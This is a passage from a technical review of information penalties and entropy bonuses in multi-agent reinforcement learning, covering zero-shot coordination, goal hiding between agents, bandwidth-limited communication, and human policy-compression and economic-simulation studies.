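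The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it has worked better in some settings than in others. Chirra and colleagues list results for the two Overcooked V2 layouts discussed earlier. In these results, the method raised self-play's cross-play scores from 36 to 47 on one layout and from −81 to −3 on the other, but lowered scores with training partners by 23 and 24 points.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* that Other-Play made cross-play worse. They tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. With three base algorithms, Other-Play lowered the average cross-play score from 13.6 to 11.9, from 7.7 to 6.1 and from 14.1 to 11.4. All the agents trained for the same number of epochs, so Other-Play may have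 needed more training.

Their own remedy is to have the training partner take a random action 20% of the time during the last fifth of training. This raised the three scores to 15.7, 11.4 and 14.7, though the last gain is within the margin of error. Random actions worked better than deliberately bad ones. So practice with a partner that sometimes fails can also help an agent work with an unfamiliar one, at least in Hanabi.

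### When enough entropy costs reward

An entropy bonus can remove arbitrary conventions without a list of symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove that in any Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a cooperative game, training with a large enough entropy weight always reaches the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable options alike, so agents from separate runs do as well together as with the partners they trained with.

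The theorem assumes that every history has a separate table entry and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues originally claimed a version for ordinary steps, but withdrew it after finding a mistake in the proof. The bonus must also count only the randomness of the current choice. If it also rewards future randomness, agents may prefer an arbitrary convention that leads to situations with more options.

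Heavy randomness lowers the score, so Forkel and colleagues make each agent always take its most likely action after training. This method works well in Hanabi. The table compares entropy weights of 0.01 and 0.05 (0.08 for five players), with four or five seeds for each.

| Players | Low entropy, own partners | Low entropy, cross-play | High entropy, own partners | High entropy, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
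| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player result beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a much more specialised algorithm. In Overcooked, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving as the entropy weight rose to 0.5, at least five times the weight used in earlier studies.

But the recipe can also fail, as Forkel and colleagues found in a small signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off, show Bob the animal for a reward of −3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for naming the animal correctly, loses 10 for a wrong answer, and can decline to guess for a reward of 1. A code such as "on means cat" earns 10, but two pairs with opposite codes lose 10 when they swap partners. The best policy without an arbitrary code is to show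 the animal, which earns 7 in total. At entropy weights of 8.1 to 8.5, the agents learned to show the animal.

If the penalty for showing the animal rises from 3 to 8, showing it is still the best policy without a code, with a total of 2, but high entropy no longer leads to that policy. At a weight of 8.1, Bob names an animal he has seen correctly 71% of the time, gets it wrong 6% of the time and otherwise declines, which earns 6.7 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 8 leaves Alice with −1.3, so she ends the game instead and receives 1. Showing the animal becomes worthwhile only when the weight is below about 4, and at weights that low the agents form arbitrary codes again.

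The ten levers are another such case. By the calculation used earlier for the colour-matching game, the habit of picking the 0.9 lever stops being an equilibrium at an entropy weight of about 0.20, while picking one of the other levers remains one until about 0.22. Above that, agents choose almost at random, with a slight preference for the nine interchangeable levers. So no entropy weight makes all runs agree on the lever that stands out. Entropy favours actions that work with an erratic partner, and the 0.9 lever gives a reward only if the partner reliably picks it too.

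The problem also appears in a larger game, the cooperative card game Yokai. Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between scores with training partners and scores with strangers only by using so much entropy that the agents could no longer learn to play. More moderate settings help. In results collected by Chirra and colleagues for the nine-card version with perfect memory, a high entropy weight left the score with training partners at 7.5 and raised the cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1. Other-Play scored only 6.6 with training partners but reached 4.8 in cross-play. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3 without any regulariser.

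### The missing test

None of these cross-play experiments used an information penalty, and the survey of methods by Chirra and colleagues, dated 30 November 2026, doesn't mention one. The Hanabi results are about entropy, relabelling and random errors, so they can't replace a test of the penalty.

The small games at least suggest what such a test might find. The penalty would not help in the lever game, because every fixed choice uses 0 bits, but it could help in the signalling game. If Alice and Bob use a code, each uses 1 bit, and the total is 10 − 2β, where β is the penalty per bit. If Alice always shows the animal, only Bob uses a bit, and the total is 7 − β. Ending the game at once earns 1 and uses no information. Showing the animal is the best of these three policies when β is between 3 and 6. If showing it reduces the reward by 8, however, it beats the code only when β is above 8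 and beats ending the game only when β is below 1, so no value of β makes it the best of the three.

Giving agents less information may not lead to fewer private conventions. Forkel and colleagues also report that, in Hanabi, agents that remembered only their latest observation needed a much higher entropy weight to work with unfamiliar teammates than agents with a longer memory did. The researchers suggest that the agents with the shorter memory had to rely on very specialised conventions to communicate.

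## Experiments that limit goals, messages and links between agents

MIPI penalised agents only for using what they knew about their teammates. Other experiments limit the messages an agent sends, the links that carry them, or information about the agent's private goal. Limiting one of these can help or harm a team, depending on which other agents need the information.

### Hiding and sharing a goal

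Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, study two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which goal earns a reward in the current episode. Bob doesn't, and has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob, to maximise

expected reward − β × I(A;G|S),

where I(A;G|S), as in InfoBot's objective, is what her action A reveals about the goal G to someone who can see her state S. A positive β makes her hide the goal, and a negative β makes her reveal it. (Strouse and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

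They calculate this information as an average KL divergence,

E[KL(π_g(a|s) || π₀(a|s))],

where π_g is Alice's policy when the goal is g, and π₀ is her habit, the average of π_g over all goals. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and in some state Alice steps left 90% of the time for one and 10% of the time for the other. Her habit is then an even split, and her step gives away 0.53 bits. If she steps up whatever the goal, it gives away nothing.

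A change in Alice's policy affects this average in two ways, so its gradient has two parts:

Σ ρ(g) [∇p(s|g)] KL + Σ ρ(g) p(s|g) ∇KL,

where the sums run over goals and states, ρ(g) is how often each goal occurs and p(s|g) is how often Alice visits state s when the goal is g. The second part can be averaged over sampled episodes. The first seems to need a model of the environment, because it asks how the policy changes the states that Alice visits. But ordinary policy-gradient methods face the same problem with rewards, and the same solution works here with the KL divergence in place of the reward. In practice, Alice subtracts β × KL from the reward at each step, which teaches her to avoid states where she would have to give the goal away. She also adjusts her policy directly to give away less in the state she is in.

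The formula for the habit π₀ weights each goal by its overall frequency, although some states may be much more common under one goal than another. The result is therefore an upper bound on I(A;G|S), and the gap can change which behaviour is favoured. Suppose Alice always starts in the middle of the bottom row and the two goals are in the top corners. The exact I(A;G|S), added up over the episode, is 1 bit whether she turns towards her goal at once or only at the top, because her position reveals the goal after her first sideways step. The formula that Strouse and colleagues use adds a penalty at every state where her behaviour would depend on the goal, so it favours turning late.

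They first tested the method in a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the two top corners, one worth +1 and the other −1. When Alice was trained to share the goal, she headed left or right with her first step. When she was trained to hide it, she went up as far as she could before turning, a route that took no more steps. The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to find the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice hid the goal than when she shared it. When Alice was trained without the regulariser, Bob's results fell in between, closer to those with a sharing Alice. The researchers trained five Alices for each setting, and the figures use the best of ten Bobs for each Alice.

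In the second game, Alice must take a longer route to hide her goal. Each player needs a key to open the goal door, and Bob has the shorter route. Alice can take the key that opens only her goal door, which shows Bob where she is going, or go out of her way for a master key that opens both doors. Without the penalty, she always took the direct route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. With the penalty, she took the master key from about half of her starting positions, and Bob beat or tied with her much less than half the time.

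So the penalty that helps against a competitor would harm a team in which Bob is a partner. InfoBot benefited from this penalty, but it had no partner. A teammate following it through the T-shaped maze would have learned nothing about the goal before the junction. Strouse and colleagues point out that Distral, a method for sharing knowledge between tasks, also penalises distance from a goal-independent habit. They suggest a possible link between transfer and competitive behaviour but don't explore it.

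Revealing more information doesn't guarantee that a partner will understand it. Strouse and colleagues note that I(A;G|S) only limits what Bob could infer, and he may infer less if he has little computing power. Bob also trained with the same Alice he had to watch, so the experiments don't show whether an agent that hadn't trained with her could infer her goal. In the grid it probably could, since walking towards a goal is an obvious sign, but a negative β would reward an arbitrary code just as much.

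### A bottleneck on messages

Agents that can send messages don't have to reveal their intentions through their movements. *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* dealt with agents that have only their local views, while *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) examines how much information a channel between agents has to carry. Its method, IMAC, subtracts β × I(X;M) from the sender's objective, where X is everything the sender knows, including messages it has received, and M is the message it sends. A scheduler combines the messages into a digest for each agent, and the same kind of penalty can apply to the digest.

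The motivation comes from the capacity of a noiseless channel, which carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second if it has a bandwidth of B hertz and K distinguishable signal levels. With 50 hertz and four levels, that is 200 bits per second, so an agent that sends ten messages a second has 20 bits for each. Limiting the bandwidth therefore limits the entropy of the messages, H(M).

But entropy and information are different, because

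H(M) = I(X;M) + H(M|X).

A sender that transmits random noise conveys no information yet fills the channel. The penalty limits only I(X;M), so IMAC also needs some control over H(M). It gets this by measuring the penalty against a fixed Gaussian, whose variance the designer chooses to suit the bandwidth. The overall distribution of messages can't lie further from this Gaussian, in KL divergence, than the penalty allows, so the control over entropy is only approximate. This bound is enough, though Wang and colleagues argue that each message comes to follow the Gaussian whatever the sender knows. Taken literally, their stronger claim would mean that the messages carry no information.

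In cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, IMAC learned faster than three other limited-bandwidth methods, TarMAC, GACML and SchedNet. It kept its lead with five and ten agents. It reached about the same reward as a version of MADDPG with unlimited communication. A moderate penalty worked best, since stronger and weaker ones slowed learning or lowered the reward. In two StarCraft battles, adding IMAC to QMIX gave a higher reward by the end of training than unlimited communication did.

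The researchers also compressed trained agents' messages to simulate a narrower channel. In navigation, this hurt MADDPG more than IMAC. They report the same for a chase in which four predators hunt two prey, but their figures are mixed. With messages compressed to a variance of 1, MADDPG predators averaged 32.9 against the six kinds of prey in the test, while two versions of IMAC averaged 26.6 and 21.4. As prey, one version of IMAC did about as well as MADDPG and the other did better.

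### Fewer numbers, codes and links

Later methods use harder limits than a penalty, and most of the papers report the reduction in message traffic. The table gives their main comparisons. The same group developed BVME and HIBCG from its earlier method, GACG, which learns which agents should communicate but doesn't compress their messages.

| Method | What it limits | Task | Baseline | Saving | Baseline's result | Method's result |
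|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVME | Size and information of each message | StarCraft, 8 units of two types | GACG with messages six times as long | 83% fewer numbers per message | 86.8% wins | 91.6% wins |
| BVME | Size and information of each message | StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | GACG with messages six times as long | 83% fewer numbers per message | 78.8% wins | 84.1% wins |
| GVQ | When to send, and a choice of 16 codes | Search and rescue, 4 agents | Sharing full observations | 71% fewer bits | 35.2% success | 38.8% success |
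| HIBCG | Links, and information in messages | StarCraft, 10 units of three types | GACG | Not given for this map | 48.8% wins | 81.4% wins |
| HIBCG | Links, and information in messages | Battle with 36 agents | QMIX, without messages | 86–87% of possible links dropped | Return of 2.19 | Return of 2.74 |

*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BVME, which cuts each message to a small fraction of the length of an observation, adds noise, and penalises the KL divergence of the message distribution from a fixed Gaussian. At equal message length, BVME won 5–10% more often than GACG on the two maps in the table. The gain nearly vanished when every agent could receive messages from every other, presumably because the messages then overlapped. The gain also depended on tuning. Across nine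 settings of the penalty, win rates ranged from 86.8% to 92.7% on one map and from 78.3% to 88.2% on the other, so the worst settings did no better than GACG with its long messages.

One experiment shows that it matters where a limit applies. In both versions the encoder produced a mean and a noise level for each message, and the penalty applied to both the mean and the noise level. In one version the agents received the noisy message during training. In the other they received only the mean, so the noise didn't restrict what they learned from. The version with noisy messages reached win rates of 88% and 80%, against 82% and 72% for the other. Once trained, though, the agents always exchange noiseless means, so the saving in the table is in how many numbers they send. Nobody measured how many bits those numbers carry.

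Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, count bits directly. In their method, GVQ, a gate determines whether an agent sends a message. If it does, an encoder summarises the agent's observation as a list of numbers, and vector quantisation replaces the list with the nearest of 16 stored codes, so each message is 4 bits. The information bottleneck applies to the summary before quantisation, so it limits the final message only indirectly.

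The task was to find and extract targets in a 20 × 20 grid, where each agent saw a 5 × 5 area. Agents that couldn't communicate succeeded 13.8% of the time. GVQ succeeded 38.8% of the time with 800 bits per episode, while a bottleneck with continuous messages and no gate managed 28.8% with 2,616 bits. Penalising agents for sending messages accounted for much of GVQ's reduction in traffic. With both penalties removed, it used 2,891 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time. A stricter gate reduced traffic to 200 bits, but success fell to 18.9%.

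The saving in bits is clear, but the improvement in success over full communication is less certain. Farooq and Iqbal also trained a full-communication network as large as their own, and it succeeded 36.1% of the time. They report a p-value of 0.048 for the difference, but a t-test based on their eight seeds and reported standard deviations gives about 0.07.

*Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) limits links as well as messages. Its method, HIBCG, sorts agents into groups and penalises links between groups more than links within a group. On the StarCraft map with marines, marauders and medivacs, this matched the division into roles. Penalising all links equally lowered the win rate from 81.4% to 54.2%, and penalising links within groups more than links between them lowered it to 51.1%. With 25 identical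 marines, the three versions won between 94.5% and 97.2% of the time. On the three-role map, however, adding only a message bottleneck to GACG raised its win rate from 48.8% to 75.5%, and HIBCG's further rise to 81.4% is no larger than the variation between seeds.

In the large battles, the penalty drove the information in the messages to nearly zero, and removing all messages from the trained teams left the results unchanged to two decimal places. HIBCG kept only 13–14% of the possible links and could evidently have dropped those too, so its advantage over QMIX there must come from an effect on training, such as more stable learning. HIBCG also builds its graph centrally by default, from all the agents' observations. A real team would have to send those observations to one place first, and the saving in links doesn't include that traffic.

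These methods assume that the whole message arrives. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) points out that IMAC's messages have no internal order, so the opening part isn't necessarily useful if the connection drops. Its method generates a message piece by piece and trains each opening portion to be useful by itself.

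### How much a limited partner needs to hear

In all of these methods, the designer picks the limit. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) tries to derive it from the agents' memories. An agent with little memory can't tell some histories apart, so it effectively sorts histories into classes. An agent with more memory sorts them more finely, and communication has to make up for that difference.

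Suppose Alice can see a card's suit, Bob can see only whether it is red or black, and all four suits are equally likely. Bob needs 1 bit from Alice to learn the suit, because he already knows the colour. An encoder that didn't account for what Bob knows would send 2 bits. This is an instance of Wyner–Ziv coding, the theory of compression for a receiver that has related information of its own.

In Nixon's main example, a small chain-shaped environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of history and an agent with one memory state distinguishes 289. If all classes are equally common, the sender needs log₂ 781 − log₂ 289, or about 1.4 bits per step, instead of the 9.6 bits needed to name a class outright. Below this critical rate, the receiver must confuse some histories that the sender treats differently. In simulation, the mismatch between the agents' beliefs and actions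 dropped sharply near 1.4 bits. When some classes are more common than others, the required rate can be lower, by a factor of up to 19 in one benchmark.

The theory assumes that both agents work from the same history and that the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender sees. These assumptions fit a sensor reporting to a controller better than they fit two robots carrying a table. The theory also assumes that the receiver knows which of the 289 classes applies, but an agent with one memory state can't remember anything from one step to the next. A real receiver with so little memory may need more than 1.4 bits.

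### Messages that a receiver can't use

A limited receiver may be unable to use a message that contains all the information it needs. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a message Bayes-sufficient if the receiver, given what it can already see, would learn nothing more about the right action from the sender's full context. An ideal receiver loses nothing by reading such a message instead of the full context. Xie, Zhou and colleagues prove that a limited receiver's loss can be almost as large as possible. In some tasks, it makes no errors with the full context but is wrong nearly half the time with a much shorter, Bayes-sufficient message.

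Suppose a long report states plainly that the receiver should go left. The sender compresses the report into 20 random-looking bits, with an odd number of ones for left and an even number for right. An ideal receiver can work out the direction by counting the ones, but a receiver that can react to only one of the bits has to guess.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea with language models. A large model with broad context wrote a message of at most 128 tokens to a smaller model, which had to choose the next step. In ContextBench, where the task is to find relevant code, the message raised the smaller model's accuracy from 63.3% to 77.5%, whereas the full context lowered it to 29.4%. In ToolSandbox, a test of using software tools, messages from the larger model lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%, while messages from a sender no larger than the receiver raised it to 91.7%. Rewriting messages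 in a stricter code with the same content lowered accuracy by 6 points on ContextBench and 3.5 points on ToolSandbox, and made no difference on a test of function calling.

They also gave the same ContextBench messages to eight different receivers. DeepSeek-R1 chose both the right file and the right action 73.1% of the time, compared with 3.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. MiniMax-M2.5 picked the right file 61.3% of the time, so it had extracted part of the information, but it then usually took the wrong action, such as reading a file it should have edited.

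### What arrives and what is acted on

For an agent that receives a message M as well as its own observation O, policy information splits into two parts:

I(O,M;A) = I(O;A) + I(M;A|O).

The last term can't exceed H(M), so a 4-bit message adds at most 4 bits to the agent's policy information. But a limit on messages does not limit I(O;A). A robot that hears from its teammate over a 1-bit channel and also watches it through a camera can still learn to depend on every quirk the camera picks up.

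A limit on policy information would discourage that dependence, but it would not reduce the bandwidth used. The teammate could stream high-definition video to the robot, and the penalty would count only the few bits that affect what the robot does. If a message limit is too tight, the agent never learns some facts it would have used, whereas if a policy penalty is too heavy, the agent has the facts but ignores them.

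For a sender, limiting messages and limiting policy information can be the same thing, because sending a message is an action. The speaker in the cooperative communication game only sends a signal, so IMAC's penalty on its messages would be the same as a penalty on its policy information. Some bottlenecks limit neither messages nor actions. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one only in training, to divide credit for the team's reward among its members.

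### Efficiency and generalisation

Most of these experiments measure efficiency. BVME and HIBCG agents play with the same teammates and on the same maps as in training. Both methods also did well on maps that randomise the units in each episode, but they had trained on the same range of teams. GVQ worked with teams of two to eight, but Farooq and Iqbal trained a separate policy for each size. MIPI's teams, by contrast, had to cope with more teammates than they had trained with. GVQ kept 85% of its performance when the channel lost 20% of messages, which is evidence of robustness to a poor connection. Nixon measures how well the receiver preserves the sender's intentions, but doesn't test either agent under new conditions.

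The predator-prey experiment tests generalisation to new opponents. Wang and colleagues trained teams with five methods and then had each team of predators hunt each team of prey. They state that IMAC's predators scored highest whichever prey they faced, but their figures show this for only four of the five prey teams. Against SchedNet's prey, IMAC's predators scored 22.67, behind TarMAC's at 32.52 and GACML's at 25.49. IMAC still has the best overall record as predator, but the comparison doesn't include IMAC without its penalty, so the advantage could come from another part of the method. The experiment also doesn't test generalisation to new teammates, because every predator hunted alongside its training partners.

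Strouse and colleagues put Alice in a new condition when they moved her from solo training to a game with Bob, but Bob had time to adapt. The experiment in which eight receivers read the same ContextBench messages comes closest to a test with unfamiliar partners, because none of them had been trained with the sender. But the sender's budget was fixed at 128 tokens, so this experiment can't show whether a tighter limit would have made its messages easier or harder for unfamiliar receivers to use.

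A tighter limit alone would probably not help when agents learn their own codes. Two GVQ teams from separate runs could number the same 16 meanings differently, and agents from one team would then misread the other's 4-bit messages, as with the codes in cooperative communication.

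## Human choices and simulated economies

An information cost could describe how people decide and still be useless for training agents, or the other way round. Evidence about people has to come from real choices by people and firms. Simulated economies instead show what would follow if decision-makers had such a cost.

### Measuring bits in people's choices

Psychologists use the term policy compression for the idea that people have limited capacity to base their actions on what they see, so they give up some reward for a policy that uses fewer bits. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, applied this idea to data from a learning game played by 36 healthy people and 49 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The players had to learn which of three keys was correct for each picture, with two to six pictures in a block.

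To estimate a player's policy information, you count how often they pressed each key for each picture. Calculating mutual information directly from these counts overestimates it. Someone who guesses on 90 trials with three pictures will seem to use about 0.03 bits, because chance makes some keys slightly more common for some pictures. Gershman and Lai instead averaged the mutual information over all the sets of true probabilities that could have produced the counts, weighting each by how plausible it is. This estimate is still slightly above zero for a guesser, because mutual information is never negative.

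They then compared each player with the optimal reward-information curve, which they calculated with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for someone who already knows the rewards. With three pictures, a player who is right 80% of the time and spreads the errors evenly uses 0.66 bits, and nobody can earn more with that many bits. Another player might know two pictures perfectly and always press the first picture's key for the third. This player uses 0.92 bits and is right 67% of the time, but 0.33 bits would be enough for that accuracy. So people who have learned some pictures and not others fall below the curve.

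Players' rewards correlated strongly with the optimal rewards for the same number of bits, at 0.94 for the healthy group and 0.92 for the patients, but both groups earned less than the optimum. The shortfall was larger with more pictures and smaller for players who used more information. Patients used less information on average and fell further below the optimum, but both groups seemed to lie on the same curve.

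These data couldn't separate an information penalty from an entropy bonus. The two are equivalent when p(a) is uniform, and in the learning model that Gershman and Lai fitted, most players' estimates of p(a) hardly moved from their uniform starting point.

### Three experiments on habit

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) designed experiments to make p(a) uneven. If people compress their policies, they should favour the key they press most often, even for pictures where it has no advantage. This is a form of perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action regardless of its reward.

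The researchers registered their analyses in advance and recruited 200 people online. Each person did three tasks with three pictures and three keys, and each task compared a control condition with a changed one. The table gives effect sizes, which are the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes.

| What changed | Policy information | Average reward | Response time | Bias towards the frequent key |
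|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture appeared three times as often | No clear change | Up, 0.34 | Down, 0.36 | Present, 0.15 and 0.25 |
| One key became correct for every picture | Down, 0.20 | Up, 0.89 | Down, 0.50 | Present, 0.31 and 0.34 |
| The time limit fell from 2 seconds to 1 | Down, 0.50 | Down, 0.49 | Down, 0.88 | Increased, 0.32 |

The bias is the most informative result. When people made errors in the first task, they pressed the frequent picture's key more often than the other wrong key, though both earned the same. For two of the pictures in the second task, people preferred the shared key to another that was equally good. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts no such preference, and neither does a version with an added working memory that learns fast and forgets. The higher reward in the first task is weaker evidence, because people also had 90 chances to learn the frequent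 picture instead of 30.

One result from the second task also fits the theory poorly. Pressing the shared key every time would have been correct on every trial and used no information. Anyone who knew this and had even a tiny penalty per bit would have done it. Yet policy information was only slightly lower than in the control condition, and it rose a little as people learned. Perhaps many participants never noticed that one key was enough.

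People who used little information gained the most from the bias. Among them, those with a stronger bias improved their reward more between conditions (a correlation of 0.32 in the first task and 0.79 in the second). People with high policy information showed no such relationship. A person's policy information was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57 between tasks. This stability could reflect a fixed capacity or how hard the person chose to try, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

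Lai and Gershman also reanalysed data from 40 people who had learned picture sets of different sizes. The bias grew slightly with the number of pictures, though not steadily.

### Response times

The theory predicts response times if people store each action as a string of bits and read the bits at a constant rate. Common actions can have short strings, so people should respond faster when their policy uses fewer bits. Across people, policy information correlated with response time at between 0.51 and 0.67. People who rush and guess would produce the same correlation, so the time-limit task is a better test.

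Like many theories, policy compression predicts more errors under time pressure, but it also predicts which errors will become more common. In that task, the same key was correct for two of the three pictures. Under time pressure, people pressed this key more often for the third picture, while errors on the other two did not clearly increase.

Policy information alone doesn't explain all the timing results. In the first task, people became faster without using less information. Lai and Gershman's model can account for this because it has a second term, which makes responses slower when a person is less certain what to do. They had added this term because people speed up during learning even where their policy information rises.

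Later work has extended the account. Two experiments in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (2024) varied the pause between trials and the number of pictures, and people adjusted their policy information to the value of their time. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (September 2025) applies the theory to choices among many actions and connects it to the Hick-Hyman law, an older finding that response times grow with the number of options. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* studies mice that turned a wheel left or right to indicate where a pattern appeared. Their dopamine response to rewards was weaker when their policy information was higher, so policy information may be reflected in brain activity as well as in choices.

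### Taste, noise or inattention

Most people in Lai and Gershman's experiments fell below the optimal curve, and they acknowledge that habits with other causes may be part of the reason. Neither of their rival models includes a simple habit that favours frequent keys without any trade-off against reward. Such a habit could produce the same bias, because the formula for the best policy under an information penalty can be rewritten as

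π(a|o) ∝ exp{[R(o,a) + β log p(a)]/β}.

This choice rule also describes someone who perceives their situation exactly, gets extra utility β log p(a) from choosing action a, and makes random logit errors.

In the earlier matching task, "left" is the correct answer 73% of the time and β = 0.5 per nat. The best inattentive policy goes left 80% of the time overall, going left on 97% of "left" observations and right on 65% of "right" ones. A fully attentive person with a preference for going left worth 0.69, plus random errors, would make exactly the same choices, so watching this task for longer won't show which explanation is correct.

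Changing the task can distinguish inattention from a fixed taste. If "left" and "right" become equally common, the inattentive person adapts until they are right 88% of the time on both, while the person with a fixed taste stays at 97% and 65%. Lai and Gershman's first task included a change of this kind, and the new bias is evidence against a fixed taste. It doesn't rule out a habit that builds up through repetition, since that would follow the new frequencies too. A stronger test would change the rewards or how hard the picture is to see while keeping the frequency of each key the same.

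### Airlines that research their routes

These explanations are harder to separate outside the laboratory because researchers often don't know what the decision-maker could have observed. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* studies which routes airlines serve. An airline's profit from a route depends on the size of the market, the airline's presence at the two airports, whether a rival enters, and a random shock. The airline doesn't know the shock in advance but can learn about it at a cost proportional to mutual information. Its entry probability then follows the usual exponential formula, where expected profit depends on the rival's entry probability.

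The data cover 7,882 US routes in the second quarter of 2010, with all low-cost carriers treated as one player and all other airlines as the other. Low-cost carriers served 23% of the routes and the others 77%. The model assumes that an airline's airport presence affects its own profit but has no direct effect on its rival's. A difference in one player's presence therefore affects the other only by changing how likely the first is to enter, so the other's response can be used to estimate the effect of competition. Entry by low-cost carriers clearly made a route less attractive to other airlines, but entry by other airlines had no significant effect on low-cost carriers.

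The cost of information can't be estimated from these data, because doubling both every profit and the cost per nat would leave every choice unchanged. The paper therefore sets the cost to 1 for both players and estimates the amount of information, which averages 0.036 nats (0.05 bits) for low-cost carriers and 0.054 nats (0.08 bits) for the others. It suggests that low-cost carriers learn less because their business model focuses on saving money.

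The model can't support that explanation. Both players have the same cost and the same distribution of shocks, so the information each acquires depends only on its probability of entering. It is highest when entering and staying out are equally likely, and falls towards zero as either choice becomes nearly certain. The difference between the airlines therefore means only that the low-cost carriers' entry probabilities were more often close to zero or one. The largest reported amounts, 0.120 and 0.133 nats, also exceed the maximum of about 0.094 that these assumptions allow. Numerical error may be responsible, as the paper says it is for some negative amounts.

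The model fits the entry decisions better than one in which airlines know their shocks exactly (a log likelihood of −5,839 against −5,987). But the two models also use differently shaped curves to convert expected profit into entry probability, and the better fit may come from the shape. Nobody outside the airlines observed the shocks, so the data can't show directly whether entry responded to them. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rewards and sees every observation, and can therefore estimate a cost in money per bit.

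### An employer who pays for attention

In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) assume a penalty for using information and use reinforcement learning to find the resulting behaviour. In a principal-agent problem, someone, such as an employer, sets incentives for others whose actions they can't fully see. Their method, RIRL, gives the employer a separate penalty for each source of information, so the penalty for looking at a worker's output can be higher than for looking at a timesheet.

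A classifier measures the bits by learning to distinguish real pairs of observation and action from shuffled pairs. If the classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, gives a pair an 80% chance of being real, that pair counts as log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. The average over real pairs estimates the mutual information. With several sources, the employer passes each one through its own noisy encoder, and a separate penalty applies to the information each encoder keeps.

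In the first simulation, an employer chooses how pay depends on output, and one worker then decides how hard to work. Output matches effort 70% of the time. As the penalty on the employer's attention increased, pay depended less on output and profit fell. This happened at lower penalties when the worker was erratic, because careful incentives have less influence on someone who often ignores them. The worker was sometimes better off with an inattentive employer, although at very high penalties the employer paid nothing. The pay schedules closely matched the form that James Mirrlees derived in 1976, but that form has four adjustable numbers, so a good match was fairly easy.

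Mu and colleagues also replaced the information cost with an entropy bonus. The employer's profit then quickly fell below what it would make by paying nothing regardless of output. An information cost shouldn't have this effect, since paying everyone nothing requires no attention.

The second simulation has four workers with hidden abilities, and an employer who sets their wages over several rounds. A worker's output is hours × (ability + effort), so the employer can mistake extra effort for ability. The employer sees hours and the team's total output without penalty, but is penalised for observing each worker's output and effort. It paid most attention to output in the first rounds, when it had the most time left to use what it learned.

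When the employer was penalised for observing output, wages moved closer together and rose on average. Overpaying a weak worker loses the employer less than underpaying a strong one, so an uncertain employer tends to pay more. The least able workers gained, the most able lost, and profit fell.

Making effort hard to observe had almost the opposite effect. A less able worker can work harder early on to look more able, and more able workers respond by working harder too, so that they still stand out. Everyone ends up working harder while wages hardly change, which leaves the workers worse off and the employer with more profit. The effect disappeared when output was also hard to observe, since working harder then didn't make a worker look more able.

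A person can benefit from having limited attention because other people change their behaviour in response. The employer would benefit from ignoring effort altogether, but within any one episode it still gains by observing effort.

These results show what an information cost can do in this model, where workers have no attention costs and the researchers chose everyone's preferences. They can't show that real managers have such a cost. That would take data on managers, for example from an experiment where people acting as employers pay to open workers' records at varying prices. If higher prices led them to open fewer records but didn't make workers' pay flatter, the simulation would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

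### Markets fitted to people

Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fitted simulated agents to human data. Each agent loses reward in proportion to the KL divergence between its policy and a fixed prior, such as equal probability for every action. The strength of this penalty varies between agents, following a normal distribution. A single network learns to play for all of them, with each agent's penalty strength as an input, so the researchers only need to fit the mean and spread of that distribution.

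They fitted the two numbers to half of the results from laboratory games and tested them on the other half. The table compares the error on the test half with the errors of the rational equilibrium and standard multi-agent learning.

| Game | People | Rational equilibrium | Standard learning | Bounded learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering scarce stock | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Choosing output, two firms | 64 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
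| Choosing output, three firms | 66 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Predicting a price | 36 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

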